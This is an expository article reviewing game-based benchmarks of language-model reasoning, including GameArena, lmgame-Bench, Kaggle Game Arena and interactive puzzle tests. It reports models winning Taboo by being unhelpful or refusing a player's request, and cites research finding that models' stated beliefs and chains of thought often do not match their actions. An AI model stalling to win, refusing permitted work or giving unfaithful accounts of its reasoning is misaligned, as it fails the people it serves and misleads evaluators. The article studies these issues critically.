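| Taboo, win rate | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Taboo, procedural | 0.6 | 0.8 |
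| Bluffing, win rate | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Bluffing, procedural | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Except for the Taboo win rates, every GameArena ranking was closer to the reasoning tests than to Chatbot Arena. But in each case, the difference between the two columns depends on how a single pair of models is ranked. The five rows also aren't independent evidence, because they cover the same five models and several of the rankings are identical.

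Five models are also too few to rule out coincidence. Of the 120 ways to rank them, one matches a given ranking exactly and four differ from it in the order of one pair, so a random ranking would reach a τ of 0.8 or higher 5 times in 120, or about 4% of the time. A two-sided test also counts equally strong disagreement, which gives p = 0.08. For a τ of 0.6, the two-sided p is 0.23.

Hu and colleagues reported one-sided p-values of 0.006 for a rank correlation of 0.8 and 0.03 for 0.6, much smaller than the exact values of 0.04 and 0.12. Their formula treats the ten pairs of models as independent, but if Claude ranks above GPT-4o and GPT-4o ranks above Llama, Claude must rank above Llama.

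Another problem with the 0.8 for Taboo is that the procedural ranking behind it puts GPT-4o second, although GPT-4o did not come second on any Taboo metric. The full order is Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini, Llama and Mistral. GPT-4o was fourth on first appearance and third on final rank, the two metrics meant to measure abductive reasoning. Ranking the models by first appearance gives a τ of 0.4 with LiveBench-Reasoning, and ranking them by final rank gives 0.6.

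Even a reliable 0.8 would not show that GameArena measures reasoning in particular. LiveBench's language section ranked these five models in the same order as its reasoning section, so GameArena's rankings agree equally well with both. GameArena's rankings may simply reflect which models were better at most things.

### Does each score measure one kind of reasoning?

Mistral's zero in Bluffing shows how a score can depend on something other than reasoning. Hu and colleagues explain that Mistral often failed to give a verdict after its five questions. In the replayed games, it never gave a correct "true" or "false", but it leaned the right way often enough that its last judgment was 1.53 steps from the truth on average. That was closer than Gemini, GPT-4o or Llama, and only Claude was closer, at 1.47.

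One Bluffing prompt may have contributed to the model's score of zero, because it told the model to give its final judgment only if it was "sufficiently confident". A cautious model that stayed silent was arguably following the instructions, but it still lost. The zero reflects a failure to give a judgment, and random guessing would have scored far higher.

Taboo has the opposite problem, because a model can win by being unhelpful. In one game, the player hinted that the secret word came from a field. Mistral asked for more clues, told the player to start the game and then asked for the first question. The confused player asked "What questions am I asking", and Mistral won with no idea what the word was. GPT-4o won another game in which it correctly identified Rivendell as the elves' home and "Super Freak" as the song, but refused to combine parts of the two names as the player asked.

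Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a model can win this way, and say this is why the Taboo win rates disagree with the other rankings. It also explains why the weakest model in the other two games came second in Taboo. The procedural metrics partly avoid the problem, because the model is asked for candidates whether or not it spoke up during the game.

A game's difficulty also depends on the secret the player chooses. One person thinks of a ball and another of a sextant. In Bluffing, one player claimed to own two cats and a turtle, which is hard to disprove, and another claimed to have met Albert Einstein at university. With 150 games per model, random assignment should spread easy and hard secrets only roughly evenly among the models. It does not correct for players who lie about the outcome to win.

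The link between each metric and a type of reasoning is also an assumption. GameArena uses first appearance and final rank to measure deduction in Akinator but abduction in Taboo. Akinator could just as well count as a test of abduction, because answers such as "probably yes" make a guitar the most likely explanation without proving that the object is one.

GameArena's results allow a simple test of these labels. If recall measures multi-hop reasoning, a model that does well on it in Akinator should also do well on it in Taboo. The recall rankings in the two games agree on five pairs of models and disagree on the other five, so Kendall's τ is 0. Llama came fourth in one and first in the other. Within Akinator, however, recall and first appearance rank all five models identically, even though first appearance is supposed to measure deduction instead.

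That second result follows partly from how it is measured, because an object that appears early will usually be on more lists. Still, the results together suggest the scores depend more on the game than on the type of reasoning they are named after. Hu and colleagues suggest that Llama did worse in Akinator because it had to ask the questions, while in Taboo it only had to respond to the player. That is plausible, and it means the "multi-hop" score in Akinator also measures skill at asking questions.

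### Does a list show what the model was thinking?

The procedural metrics also assume that the candidate list a model writes after the game reflects what guided its moves during the game. One of the study's examples raises doubts about this. In the electric guitar game, Gemini's list after round 14 put the acoustic guitar first and the electric guitar second, but its next move in the real game was to guess the electric guitar. When replayed at round 13, Gemini also said it would next ask whether people play the instrument by plucking the strings. In the real game, it had asked whether the object was a guitar.

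Some of this is randomness, since a language model can respond differently to the same text. But the request for a list also changes the task, because it includes the instruction to "be as diverse as possible". A model that had narrowed the options to two, but was not yet very confident, would have to add three more to reach the minimum of five. That might explain why a ukulele was still on Gemini's last list.

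Researchers call a stated explanation faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. Recent studies of games have found that models' stated beliefs don't reliably predict their actions. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested three open models with 20 to 70 billion parameters. The models played simple two-player games with points, a version of poker, and The Chameleon, a party game in which one player doesn't know the secret word and has to bluff.

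The researchers recorded the numbers inside each model just before it chose a move. They trained a simple formula, called a probe, to predict a hidden fact, such as an opponent's card, from those numbers. They also gave the model the same text and asked it for the hidden fact. The probe was more accurate than the model's answers in four of five comparisons. A model's answers can therefore leave out information that is present in its internal numbers.

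The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where the models' own answers were better than the researchers' readings. That task is the closest of the five to Taboo, but this result is weak evidence in GameArena's favour because the researchers could not use their usual probe on words and used a cruder method instead.

A probe can show that a model holds some information, but not that the model uses it, and in these games the models often used it poorly. Sobotka and colleagues calculated that choosing the best move given the information they had extracted would have improved the result in about 95% of games. A model may therefore produce a good candidate list and still play badly, or produce a bad list despite having more information than it reports.

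*Instrumenting Failure* (2026) found a similar gap in card games, using models from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. On average, the models' stated beliefs about hidden cards were further from the correct probabilities than those of a player that ignored the betting. The Qwen and Mistral models' moves matched their stated beliefs only somewhat more often than chance, and the OLMo models' moves did so no more often than chance. A difference in the instructions could account for some of the mismatch, because the models were told to assume an opponent with no weaknesses to exploit when asked for their beliefs, but were given no description of the opponent when asked for a move.

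GameArena tries to avoid such mismatches by giving the model the full game again, but this may not be enough. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) had models role-play people with various backgrounds in a game about trusting a partner with money. The models often acted differently in these roles from how they said such people would act. Describing the task when asking about beliefs did not make the models' answers more consistent with their actions.

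Stronger models may be more reliable. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. Suppose a model gives many patients a 30% chance of being ill but decides to treat only some of them. If those patients turn out to be ill more often than the rest, the model's decisions must reflect information missing from its stated probability. The researchers found such information, but only a little of it in the strongest models.

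One could adapt this test to GameArena by checking whether the model's next guess predicts the right object better than its list does. But the medical tasks required only a single probability, which is easier to report than a ranked list of every object a player might be thinking of.

Much of the other research concerns chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains that researchers often test whether this reasoning is faithful by looking for contradictions. A model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, then yes again when asked the reverse, with a sensible-looking argument each time. Newer models, trained to reason at length before answering, were generally more faithful, but not completely. None of GameArena's five models was of this kind. *Lie to Me*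 (2026) concludes from earlier work that faithfulness also depends on the task and on how the reasoning is structured, so no single figure describes how faithful a model is.

A chain of thought can influence the answer. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares it to a person thinking out loud, with each step feeding into the next. But GameArena's lists came too late to influence the moves. They show what a model can infer from the conversation so far, but not whether it used that inference when choosing its moves.

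### From human players to video games

The team kept human players in one later project. lmgame-org's *AI Space Escape* contains the software for a game on Roblox, a platform where people play games made by other users. The game was still meant to rank models while people enjoyed themselves. Unpaid Roblox players would test GameArena's appeal much better than a paid survey, but the project page has no results.

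The team shifted its main work to video games that a model plays alone. In 2025 it tested several models on *Ace Attorney*, a courtroom game in which the player looks for contradictions between testimony and evidence. OpenAI's o1 scored 26 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20, according to The Decoder's *Researchers use popular Ace Attorney video game*. The researchers said at the time that success required reasoning and "not just memorization".

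The GameArena team soon found that memory played a larger part in game scores than it had first appeared. *Ace Attorney* has been popular for years, and fans have posted its dialogue online. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) reported that models whose output more closely resembled these transcripts tended to score higher. The correlation disappeared after the researchers hid the characters' names, reworded the text and made the models reason before acting. GameArena is less exposed to this problem because its players supply new secrets and answers.

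*lmgame-Bench* tested 13 models on *Ace Attorney*, *Super Mario Bros*, *Tetris*, *2048*, *Candy Crush* and the box-pushing puzzle *Sokoban*. Without help, 40% of the runs by models that could process images did no better than random play. The team therefore built a harness, software that connects a model to a game. It can describe the screen in words, keep a record of recent moves and add notes about past mistakes.

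The harness had a large effect on the ranking. In *Candy Crush* without it, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 177, while o3 scored 106, below the 116.5 for random moves. With it, o3 came first with 647 and Gemini scored 416. Each o3 figure comes from a single run because the model was expensive, so the exact size of the jump is uncertain.

Switching the parts of the harness on and off shows more about what limits a model than GameArena's labels do. In *Sokoban*, o4-mini scored only 1.3 points with or without a record of its moves, but 5.3 once it had a text description of the board, so its main difficulty had been reading the picture. In *2048*, GPT-4o's score rose from 70 to 107 with the memory features but only to 73 with a text description, so the lack of memory mattered more there. Even 107 was barely above the 100 for random play.

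The final version of *lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) criticised earlier game benchmarks for mixing several skills together and presented these switches as a way to examine each skill separately. But even when the games don't require a model to read a picture, they don't test reasoning alone. The 2025 version concluded that the games test "compositional capabilities rather than isolated skills", a more modest claim than the team had made for GameArena.

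The team tried to identify those capabilities by comparing the game rankings with 20 other benchmarks. Rankings on *Sokoban* were associated with mathematics and programming, and rankings on *Ace Attorney* with language. But the comparison covered only eight models, and the formula for predicting each game's ranking had five weights and a constant to adjust, so a close fit is weak evidence that the team identified the right capabilities.

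A training experiment gives better evidence because the researchers changed one thing and measured the results. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a simple version of *Sokoban*, then tested it on other tasks.

| Task | Before training | After training on *Sokoban* |
|---|---|---|
| *Sokoban*, small board | 11.3 | 24.2 |
| *Tetris*, one type of block | 9.0 | 17.6 |
| Stacking blocks on a grid | 9.0 | 29.5 |
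| Shopping on a simulated website | 7.0 | 19.1 |
| Mathematical word problems | 89.5 | 89.0 |
| Database queries | 25.0 | 17.5 |

The model improved at other tasks that involve planning a series of moves, but not at mathematics, and it became worse at writing database queries. *Sokoban* therefore seems to require a skill that only some other tasks share. With results from only one small model, we can't tell how far this holds for larger ones, and some of the improvement may have come from learning to handle tasks with many turns.

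The new games also gave an example of a model describing what to do and then failing to do it. In *Super Mario Bros*, a model could explain that Mario needed to keep up his speed and height to clear a pipe, then misjudge how long to hold the jump. In the slides for their conference talk, *Lmgame Bench*, Hu, Huo and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing gap". The game paused while the model chose its next action, so slow responses did not cause the gap. But the model saw only one picture after each action and could not see how high Mario had jumped, so missing information may partly explain it.

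In the same slides, the team describes its mission as studying new ways to evaluate AI and the changing role of people in evaluation. Its list of possible future work includes matches between language models, which would need no human players.

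## What do games between models add, and what do they leave out?

When language models play against each other, the rules decide who wins, so nobody has to judge an answer. The best model at one game can lose heavily at another. Game results are much weaker evidence of how well a model works with a person.

The largest project of this kind is Kaggle Game Arena, a Google platform separate from GameArena, which uses human players. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, argue that votes are noisy because judges apply inconsistent standards and tend to favour long or flattering answers. A win at chess doesn't depend on a judge's taste. Opponents also get stronger as developers release better models, so the team expects games to keep distinguishing between models after fixed tests have saturated.

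The result of a game is objective, but people still choose the games, rules and instructions, and those choices can affect which model wins. The advantage of facing ever stronger opponents comes from competition rather than from games in particular, since models in Chatbot Arena face them too.

### Chess, poker and Werewolf

The team chose 11 models from five companies in February 2026. All of them played chess, ten played poker and eight played Werewolf. None of the models used outside tools. At each turn, the harness gave the model a text description of the game so far and prompted it for one action.

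In chess, each pair of models played 40 games, 20 with each colour. The model was given the current position and all previous moves, but no list of legal moves. If it chose an illegal move, the harness reported only that the move was not legal, and the model had three more tries before it lost the game. The instructions told the model to play its strongest move, since it might otherwise have treated the request as a friendly game.

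In **poker**, each pair played 20,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, in which players bet on two private cards and up to five shared ones. Both players started each hand with chips worth 100 big blinds (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). They played in sessions of 100 hands, and a model could read all the earlier hands in its session. The site revealed both players' private cards after every hand, even if one player had folded, which made it easier to learn an opponent's habits than in ordinary poker. The score was the average number of big blinds won per 100 hands.

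In **Werewolf**, two of the eight players are secretly werewolves and try to eliminate the others at night. The other six form the village, which has four ordinary villagers, a Seer who learns one player's role each night, and a Doctor who protects one player each night. By day, everyone debates and votes on whom to expel. The models played 31,472 games.

The usual Werewolf rules gave the village an easy strategy, in which the Seer announced its role at once and the Doctor protected it every night. To find fairer rules, the team had Gemini 3 Pro play all eight seats in 500 games for each set of rules. The village won 73.4% of games under the usual rules and 56.7% once the Doctor could no longer protect itself or the same player twice in a row, the first speaker and voter rotated, and tied votes eliminated nobody.

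### Dealing the same cards twice

A poker player can win for a long time on good cards alone. Kaggle Game Arena reduces the effect of luck with mirrored deals, also called duplicate poker. The two models play 100 hands, then play the same 100 deals again with seats and cards swapped.

Suppose the cards in one seat are worth 300 chips more than those in the other, and model A is 80 chips better than model B over 100 hands. A wins 380 chips with the good cards and loses 220 with the bad ones. Its average result is a win of 80 chips, which equals its advantage in skill.

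Real mirrored sessions cancel out less completely, because the models bet differently the second time and draw different conclusions about each other. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), a November follow-up by Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, allows a rough check. Accounting for the mirrored pairs narrowed the margins of error for poker by about 10%, equivalent to playing roughly 23% more sessions. That calculation counts only who won each session, so the benefit for chip totals could be different.

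### Separating the player from the role

In Werewolf, a model's win rate depends partly on the roles it draws. Suppose two equally good models each win 57% of their games on the village's side and 43% as werewolves. If one is on the village's side in 80% of its games and the other in 60%, their overall win rates are about 54% and 51%.

Game-theoretic evaluation avoids this by comparing models in the same role. It treats the comparison as a game with three imaginary players. One chooses a role, and the other two each choose a language model. If v(A, r) is model A's win rate in role r, the payoffs are:

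- first model chooser: v(A, r) − v(B, r)
- second model chooser: v(B, r) − v(A, r)
- role chooser: |v(A, r) − v(B, r)|

The role chooser therefore gains most from roles in which the models' win rates differ most. If model A wins 60% of its games as a werewolf and model B wins 50%, choosing werewolf earns 10 points. If they win 56% and 55% as villagers, choosing villager earns only 1 point.

The method then looks for an equilibrium, a mix of match-ups in which none of the three could gain by departing from its part. Many such mixes may exist, so the method picks the one that spreads its weight most widely over models and roles. It also gives less weight to differences that could easily be due to chance. A model's rating is its average advantage over the opponents and roles in this mix.

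The rating therefore measures how a model does in the most revealing match-ups rather than how often it wins. Three simpler methods, including an Elo rating, ranked the eight models in the same order. Its advantages over them were narrower margins of error and separate results for each role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, did badly as the Seer, perhaps because they struggled to share what they knew without attracting suspicion.

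The full set of games contained no rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Random samples of 1,000 games contained about two on average, so a smaller contest could easily have produced cycles that were only noise.

### The chess leader lost money at poker

The table shows the ten models that played both chess and poker.

| Model | Chess rating | Poker, big blinds per 100 hands | Werewolf rating |
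|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | −15.2 | 0.10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | +5.5 | −0.36% |
| o3 | 1009 | +29.7 | |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 | −1.12% |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 | −5.28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | −19.2 | −5.23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 | −6.78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 | −1.31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +12.8 | −3.67% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | −10.1 | |

The chess ratings come from the Bradley-Terry model, with the weakest language model set at zero, so they can't be compared with human players' ratings. Gemini 3 Pro's 392-point lead over GPT-5.2 implies that it would win about 90% of the points in games between them, counting a draw as half a point. In poker, GPT-5.2 was the only model with an advantage over every opponent, while Gemini 3 Pro came eighth out of ten. The gap between the two models is well outside the margin of error in both games.

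The chess and poker rankings put 26 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order. Two unrelated rankings would agree on 22 or 23. A single "reasoning" score built from these games would therefore depend mostly on how the games were weighted, much as a model's arena score depends on what users ask.

Gemini 3 Pro did well when it could see everything, but it also led Werewolf, where players hide almost everything that matters. Its poor poker result may therefore come from something narrower than trouble with hidden information, such as a habit of folding too often.

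A model's poker score also depends on its opponents, because one model's winnings are another's losses. GPT-5 mini accounted for about two-thirds of the net losses. Grok 4 came third overall despite having a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. One of those three was GPT-5 mini, which Grok 4 beat in 90% of their matches. However, GPT-5 mini beat Gemini 3 Pro in 65% of their matches.

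### What the move records show

Kaggle Game Arena records every move, so researchers can look for the point where a game was won. The team used Stockfish, a very strong chess program, to estimate each side's chance of winning after every move. The models were roughly level in the opening, but the Gemini models pulled steadily ahead in the middle of the game, while DeepSeek V3.2 and the Claude models fell behind.

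Illegal moves followed a similar pattern. The Gemini models needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 needed more than five and often more than ten. In games with many retries, only about 10–20% of the retries came in the first half of the game. A common mistake was to leave the king in check. Weaker models may repeat familiar openings, then lose track of the board once they have to work out the position themselves. A chess rating therefore partly measures whether a model can keep track of the pieces from a line of text.

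The poker records show how differently the models bet. In two-player poker, one player posts the small blind and the other posts the big blind. Before the shared cards appear, the player with the small blind acts first. If that player raises, the other can fold, call or re-raise.

| Model | Hands it chose to play | Opened with a raise | Folded big blind to a raise | Re-raised from big blind | Result |
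|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96% | 92% | 8% | 35% | +46.6 |
| Grok 4 | 92% | 95% | 13% | 57% | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83% | 88% | 23% | 12% | +17.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 53% | 44% | 6% | −15.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 90% | 98% | 21% | 18% | −94.9 |

Gemini 3 Pro folded far more hands than the others, which probably cost it money, because a player loses a forced bet with every fold. But GPT-5 mini, which raised with almost every hand, did worse than a player who always folded, who could lose at most 75 big blinds per 100 hands. The difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini must come largely from how they played after the first round of betting, which these percentages don't describe.

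Measuring individual steps was harder in Werewolf. The team tried several measures, including how accurately players identified werewolves and how often they voted successfully. All the models scored about the same on both, because players tended to agree on a target before voting. Moves that look like mistakes can also be the result of good reasoning. A werewolf may vote against its partner to look innocent, and a Seer may do best to sacrifice itself.

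*Game Reasoning Arena* (2025), by Cipolina-Kun, Nezhurina and Jitsev, records the reasoning that models write down as they play small games such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and a simplified form of poker. Unlike Kaggle's chess harness, the software lists the legal moves. It asks the model to explain its strategy before choosing one, then sorts the explanations by keyword. For example, it counts "corner" as positional reasoning, "prevent" as blocking, and "opponent" as thinking about the other player.

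The model Kimi K2 wrote almost entirely about its opponent in simplified poker and the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate, but used a wider range of reasoning in Connect Four. Cipolina-Kun and colleagues took such differences as a sign that stronger models adapt their reasoning to the game. The keywords can't really show this, because it is hard to discuss the prisoner's dilemma without mentioning the other player. A bad argument for blocking also counts the same as a good one. Unlike GameArena's candidate lists, though, the explanations come before the move and can influence it.

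### Ten games in one ranking

The September report acknowledged that three games were only a start and that giving every pair of models the same number of games wasted money on one-sided contests. By November, Kaggle Game Arena had ten games and 39 models. Plomecka and colleagues describe a scheduler that stops pairing two models once the results show with enough confidence which is stronger. It cut the number of games by 61.7%, to 147,015, and the cost from about $3.8 million to $1.4 million. Poker alone cost $1 million, or about $35 per 100-hand session.

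The new combined ranking gives each game equal weight. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 424 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon (361), Claude Fable 5.2 (356) and GPT-6 Astra (313). Carbon led six of the nine games it played, including chess, bargaining and a word game similar to Codenames. But it came last of the 39 models in Dots and Boxes, a pencil-and-paper game in which players draw lines and claim the squares they complete. It wrote about 46,000 tokens per turn there, more than in any other game, so lack of effort does not explain the result, which could reflect a real weakness or a problem with that game's harness.

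Two models with nearly equal overall scores can have very different strengths. In the ranking's first release, Claude Opus 5 had 247 points and GPT-5.6 Sol had 243. The table shows their November ranks in seven of the games and their head-to-head results.

| Game | Opus 5's rank | Sol's rank | Opus wins–draws–Sol wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 6 | 27 | 4–0–0 |
| Four in a Row | 6 | 23 | 8–0–2 |
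| Dots and Boxes | 7 | 18 | 28–0–8 |
| Lines of Action | 6 | 11 | 14–1–3 |
| Chess | 26 | 13 | 0–0–8 |
| Poker | 6 | 2 | 82–0–118 |
| Bargaining | 30 | 12 | 2–12–8 |

To describe such differences, Plomecka and colleagues asked 15 game researchers and enthusiasts to rate how much each game demands of six abilities, including planning, spatial reasoning and language, then combined the ratings with each model's results to produce a skill profile. On a scale of 0 to 5, chess scored 4.9 for planning and 3.9 for spatial reasoning, and checkers scored 4.4 and 3.5. Opus 5 ranked sixth in checkers but 26th in chess, and Sol did the reverse, even though these ratings imply that a model good at one game should be good at the other.

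The labels evidently leave out something important, perhaps how much of each game was in a model's training data. GameArena's labels for deduction and abduction had the same problem. The profiles can also hide a failure. Carbon was at or near the top for all six abilities even though it came last in Dots and Boxes, which the experts rated 4 out of 5 for planning, tactics and spatial reasoning.

Some newer models still ranked much higher in chess than in poker. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, came seventh of 39 in chess and 27th of 28 in poker. But Gemini 3.7 Flash came fourth in chess and fifth in poker, so not every Google model is weak at poker.

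More games don't remove the risk of saturation either. Researchers have proved that perfect play in checkers always ends in a draw, so the game could not separate two perfect players. Models' current checkers ratings span more than 1,300 points, which suggests that most models are still far from that limit.

### How much depends on the harness?

In September 2026 the platform switched eight models to an updated harness and replayed their games. All eight gained points in the combined ranking, from 21 for Grok 4.3 to 101 for Claude Opus 4.6. A 101-point gain turns an even contest into one the model wins 64% of the time. Opus 4.6 rose from 21st to 13th among the 23 models in the first release.

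Newer opponents also joined between the two rankings, so the harness may not explain all of the change in scores. But the 15 models that kept their old submissions moved by no more than 27 points, and their order barely changed. The change of harness evidently made a real difference for most of the eight. Five were Claude models, whose earlier scores had probably understated how well they could play.

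Other competitors' errors can also distort a ranking. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a contest at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in which 76 teams entered 944 agents in four games. In the contest's final stage, an illegal clue immediately ended 38.6% of games in its version of Codenames. The prisoner's dilemma had no recorded errors, probably because players had only two choices and the software turned every invalid answer into "cooperate".

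The problem was worst in Secret Mafia, which is similar to Werewolf. The top agent among the smaller models made errors in only 4 of its 130 games, but another player made an error in 129 of them. In 61 games, an opponent's error ended play. Games that ended this way lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with the usual 8 to 12. The agent's rank therefore shows that it followed the rules reliably, but is much weaker evidence of its skill at deception. *MINDGAMES* recommends interpreting a ranking this way when more than about 30% of games contain errors and failed games typically end before the halfway point.

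Kaggle's Werewolf harness is more forgiving. A model that repeatedly gives an answer the software can't read misses a turn, but the game continues. A Seer that misses a turn still weakens its side.

### What a win leaves out

None of these games includes a person. A model can win at chess without explaining itself clearly, noticing that someone is confused or asking what they want. Kaggle's word game does require cooperation, but each team consists of two copies of the same model, one giving clues and the other guessing. The copies probably make similar associations, so a clue that works between them might baffle a human partner.

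Some skill may also come from memory. The chess models all favoured the same opening, the Sicilian Defence, so the team ran a second contest that started from 20 different openings. The ranking hardly changed, with the two Gemini models first again and GPT-5.2 fourth, so the result didn't depend on one favourite opening. But the new openings were the most popular ones on Lichess, a large chess site, so the models had probably seen many games with them too. Unusual starting positions would be a stricter test of whether the models rely on memory.

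Skill at games also may not carry over to ordinary work. In the NeurIPS contest, one team trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the games. In the ranking that covered three of the four games, it beat GPT-5, a much larger model that was given instructions but no such training, even though GPT-5 would almost certainly be more useful in an office.

Training on games can improve play in other games. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on three social games and tested it against a much stronger opponent. Its win rate rose from 33% to 81% on those games and from 39% to 54% on three others. About a third of the improvement carried over, but only to games of a similar kind. In the earlier *Sokoban* experiment, training improved performance on other planning tasks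 but not on mathematics.

Finally, Google runs the platform, and its models led two of the first three games. Gemini 3 Pro, which won at Werewolf, had also helped to set the rules. The team used it to balance the two sides rather than to favour a particular model, but another model might have led to different rules. However, the code and game records are public, all models got the same instructions, and Google's models did poorly at poker. Chatbot Arena's voters also ranked Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon first and second on text in November, so their lead over the other models is not limited to Google's platform.

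The lack of poker results may help Carbon, Argon and Claude Fable 5.2 in the combined ranking. The platform last updated its poker data on 8 October, so it has none for these three models. Carbon stays first if any one of the ten games is left out, but nobody knows how well it would play poker, in which Gemini 3 Pro lost many chips.

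## Can interactive tasks without an opponent test reasoning more cleanly?

Removing the opponent makes a test easier to control, but no such test yet measures reasoning alone. In these tests, the model starts without some of the information it needs, chooses what to ask or try, and must reach a hidden answer or goal that can be checked. Akinator works this way, with a person answering the questions. In newer tasks, a program or another language model responds instead, so researchers can give every model the same puzzle and change one part of it at a time.

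### Questioning a judge

In *Interactive Benchmarks*, Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call one kind of interactive task without an opponent an "interactive proof". A language model that has the solution acts as judge, and the model being tested has 20 rounds to find it. One test uses 46 situation puzzles, short stories that make little sense without a missing fact. In one, a child knocks a man over outside a school and taunts him, and the man is delighted. The solution is that the child had asked which class he was in, and the man, nearly 30, was pleased to look so young.

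In each round the model either asks a yes-or-no question or proposes a full explanation. The judge answers questions with "yes", "no", "both" (parts of the question are true and parts false) or "irrelevant", and explanations with "correct" or "incorrect". A wrong explanation uses a round, but the model can continue if rounds remain.

When six models had to explain the puzzles without asking questions, none solved any, so they were probably not reciting solutions from their training data. With 20 rounds, Gemini 3 Flash solved 14 of the 46 (30.4%), GPT-5 mini solved eight, DeepSeek V3.2 seven and Qwen3-max two. Gemini's lead over GPT-5 mini is only six puzzles and could be luck. The extra rounds also allow extra guesses, so the improvement over zero doesn't come only from asking questions. A better comparison would give models several guesses but no questions.

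### Twenty rounds on one puzzle

In another puzzle, the narrator has always shared a bed with his two older brothers. One dies of an illness, and soon after, the narrator kills the other. The solution is that the brothers had slept on either side of him and he couldn't get used to the empty space, so he planned to cut the surviving brother in half and put one half on each side.

The model began well by asking whether the death had changed the sleeping arrangement, and the judge said yes. It then asked whether the second brother had slept in the middle, whether the eldest had, and whether the narrator had. The judge answered no to the first two, so the third question could have only one answer and wasted a round. The model wasted another round by asking whether the bed was a piece of furniture.

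By round 16 the model had established that the narrator was used to being squeezed from both sides. In round 17 it proposed that he had killed his brother and laid the body on the empty side, which the judge rejected. It then asked whether he had used the body as a barrier or weight. The judge said yes, although the solution mentions neither. In round 19 the model asked whether he had divided the body in two, and in round 20 it gave the correct explanation.

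This record is much more informative than the result, because it shows which questions were useful and how the model recovered from a wrong answer. It also shows how easily the result could have changed, since one more wasted question would have meant failure, and a more lenient judge might have accepted the explanation in round 17. Guessing the last detail probably depended as much on knowing this kind of riddle as on logic.

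### When the judge supplies the hard step

Yue and colleagues used the same format for 52 difficult mathematics problems, letting the model ask a judge whether an intermediate claim is true. Grok 4.1 Fast solved 76.9% of the problems, GPT-5 mini 73.1% and Kimi K2 34.6%. The researchers also had each model make several separate attempts without a judge, using roughly the same total amount of text. Scores were about 20–50% lower, which the researchers took as a sign that separate attempts underestimate what models can do.

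But the judge gives the model information it wouldn't get from separate attempts. One math problem starts with a list of n different whole numbers between −k and k, where n is odd. Each move replaces two numbers, x and y, with x + y and −(x + y). The task is to count the starting lists that cannot become all zeros in n moves.

The model tried five claims, then asked whether a list can reach all zeros exactly when it contains a zero or a pair of opposites, such as 4 and −4. The judge said yes. All that remained was to count the lists with neither, by choosing n of the k sizes and a sign for each:

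C(k, n) × 2ⁿ

Here C(k, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from k. If n and k are both 3, for example, there are eight such lists. The hardest part of the solution is proving that they can't reach all zeros, which the model never had to do. It did have to think of the right condition, which is a useful skill but different from proving it.

The budgets may not have matched either. Grok's separate attempts averaged only 209 tokens, which is very little for such hard problems, so the count probably left out hidden reasoning.

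The choice of judge also affects the scores. With different judges, DeepSeek's result in mathematics ranged from 34.6% to 48.1% and Gemini's from 59.6% to 69.2%, though Gemini scored higher with every judge. Grok was both the judge and the top scorer in the main experiment. The check with other judges didn't include Grok as a player, so we can't tell whether it benefited from questioning a copy of itself.

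Judges disagreed more in a third test, in which models rebuild a web page from an incomplete description and ask yes-or-no questions about the original. GPT-5 mini led Grok by less than 1 point with one judge (58.1 to 57.2) and by about 11 with another (42.2 to 31.3). In the main experiment, no model scored more than 4 points higher with 20 rounds of questions than with one. The web-page scores therefore mostly reflect how well a model writes web pages, whereas the situation puzzles can't be solved without interaction.

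### Letting a program answer

A program that stores the hidden answer can respond to questions about it without misjudging them. *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents 474 games built this way. In a simple one, the program picks a number from 1 to 4, and the model can ask whether it is odd, whether it is greater than some number, or whether it is a particular number. Asking whether the number is odd and whether it is greater than 2 always identifies it.

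Each game has five difficulty levels, set mainly by the number of possible hidden answers. This lets the researchers control difficulty much more finely than if a human player chose the secret. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 81.3% at the easiest level to 67.9% at the hardest, and GPT-5.4's fell from 60.6% to 40.5%.

The average success rates depend partly on how the team chose the games. The team used language models to generate more than 2,000 candidate games, then removed those that were ambiguous, gave suspicious results, or were solved by its trial models more than 90% or less than 10% of the time. Comparisons between models are therefore more informative than any one model's success rate.

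Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 74.2% of the tasks overall and Claude 4.5 solved 73.6%, but Claude needed nearly twice as many turns when it succeeded (12.9 compared with 6.8). GPT-5.4 solved 49.2%.

Some failures came from formatting errors. Models had to put every question and answer inside the right tags, and a single reply that the program couldn't read ended the game. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 316 games this way. If that count covers all 2,370 combinations of game and level, formatting caused about half of its failures, and without those errors it might have solved as many as 87% of the combinations. Formatting caused only about a tenth of GPT-5.4's failures.

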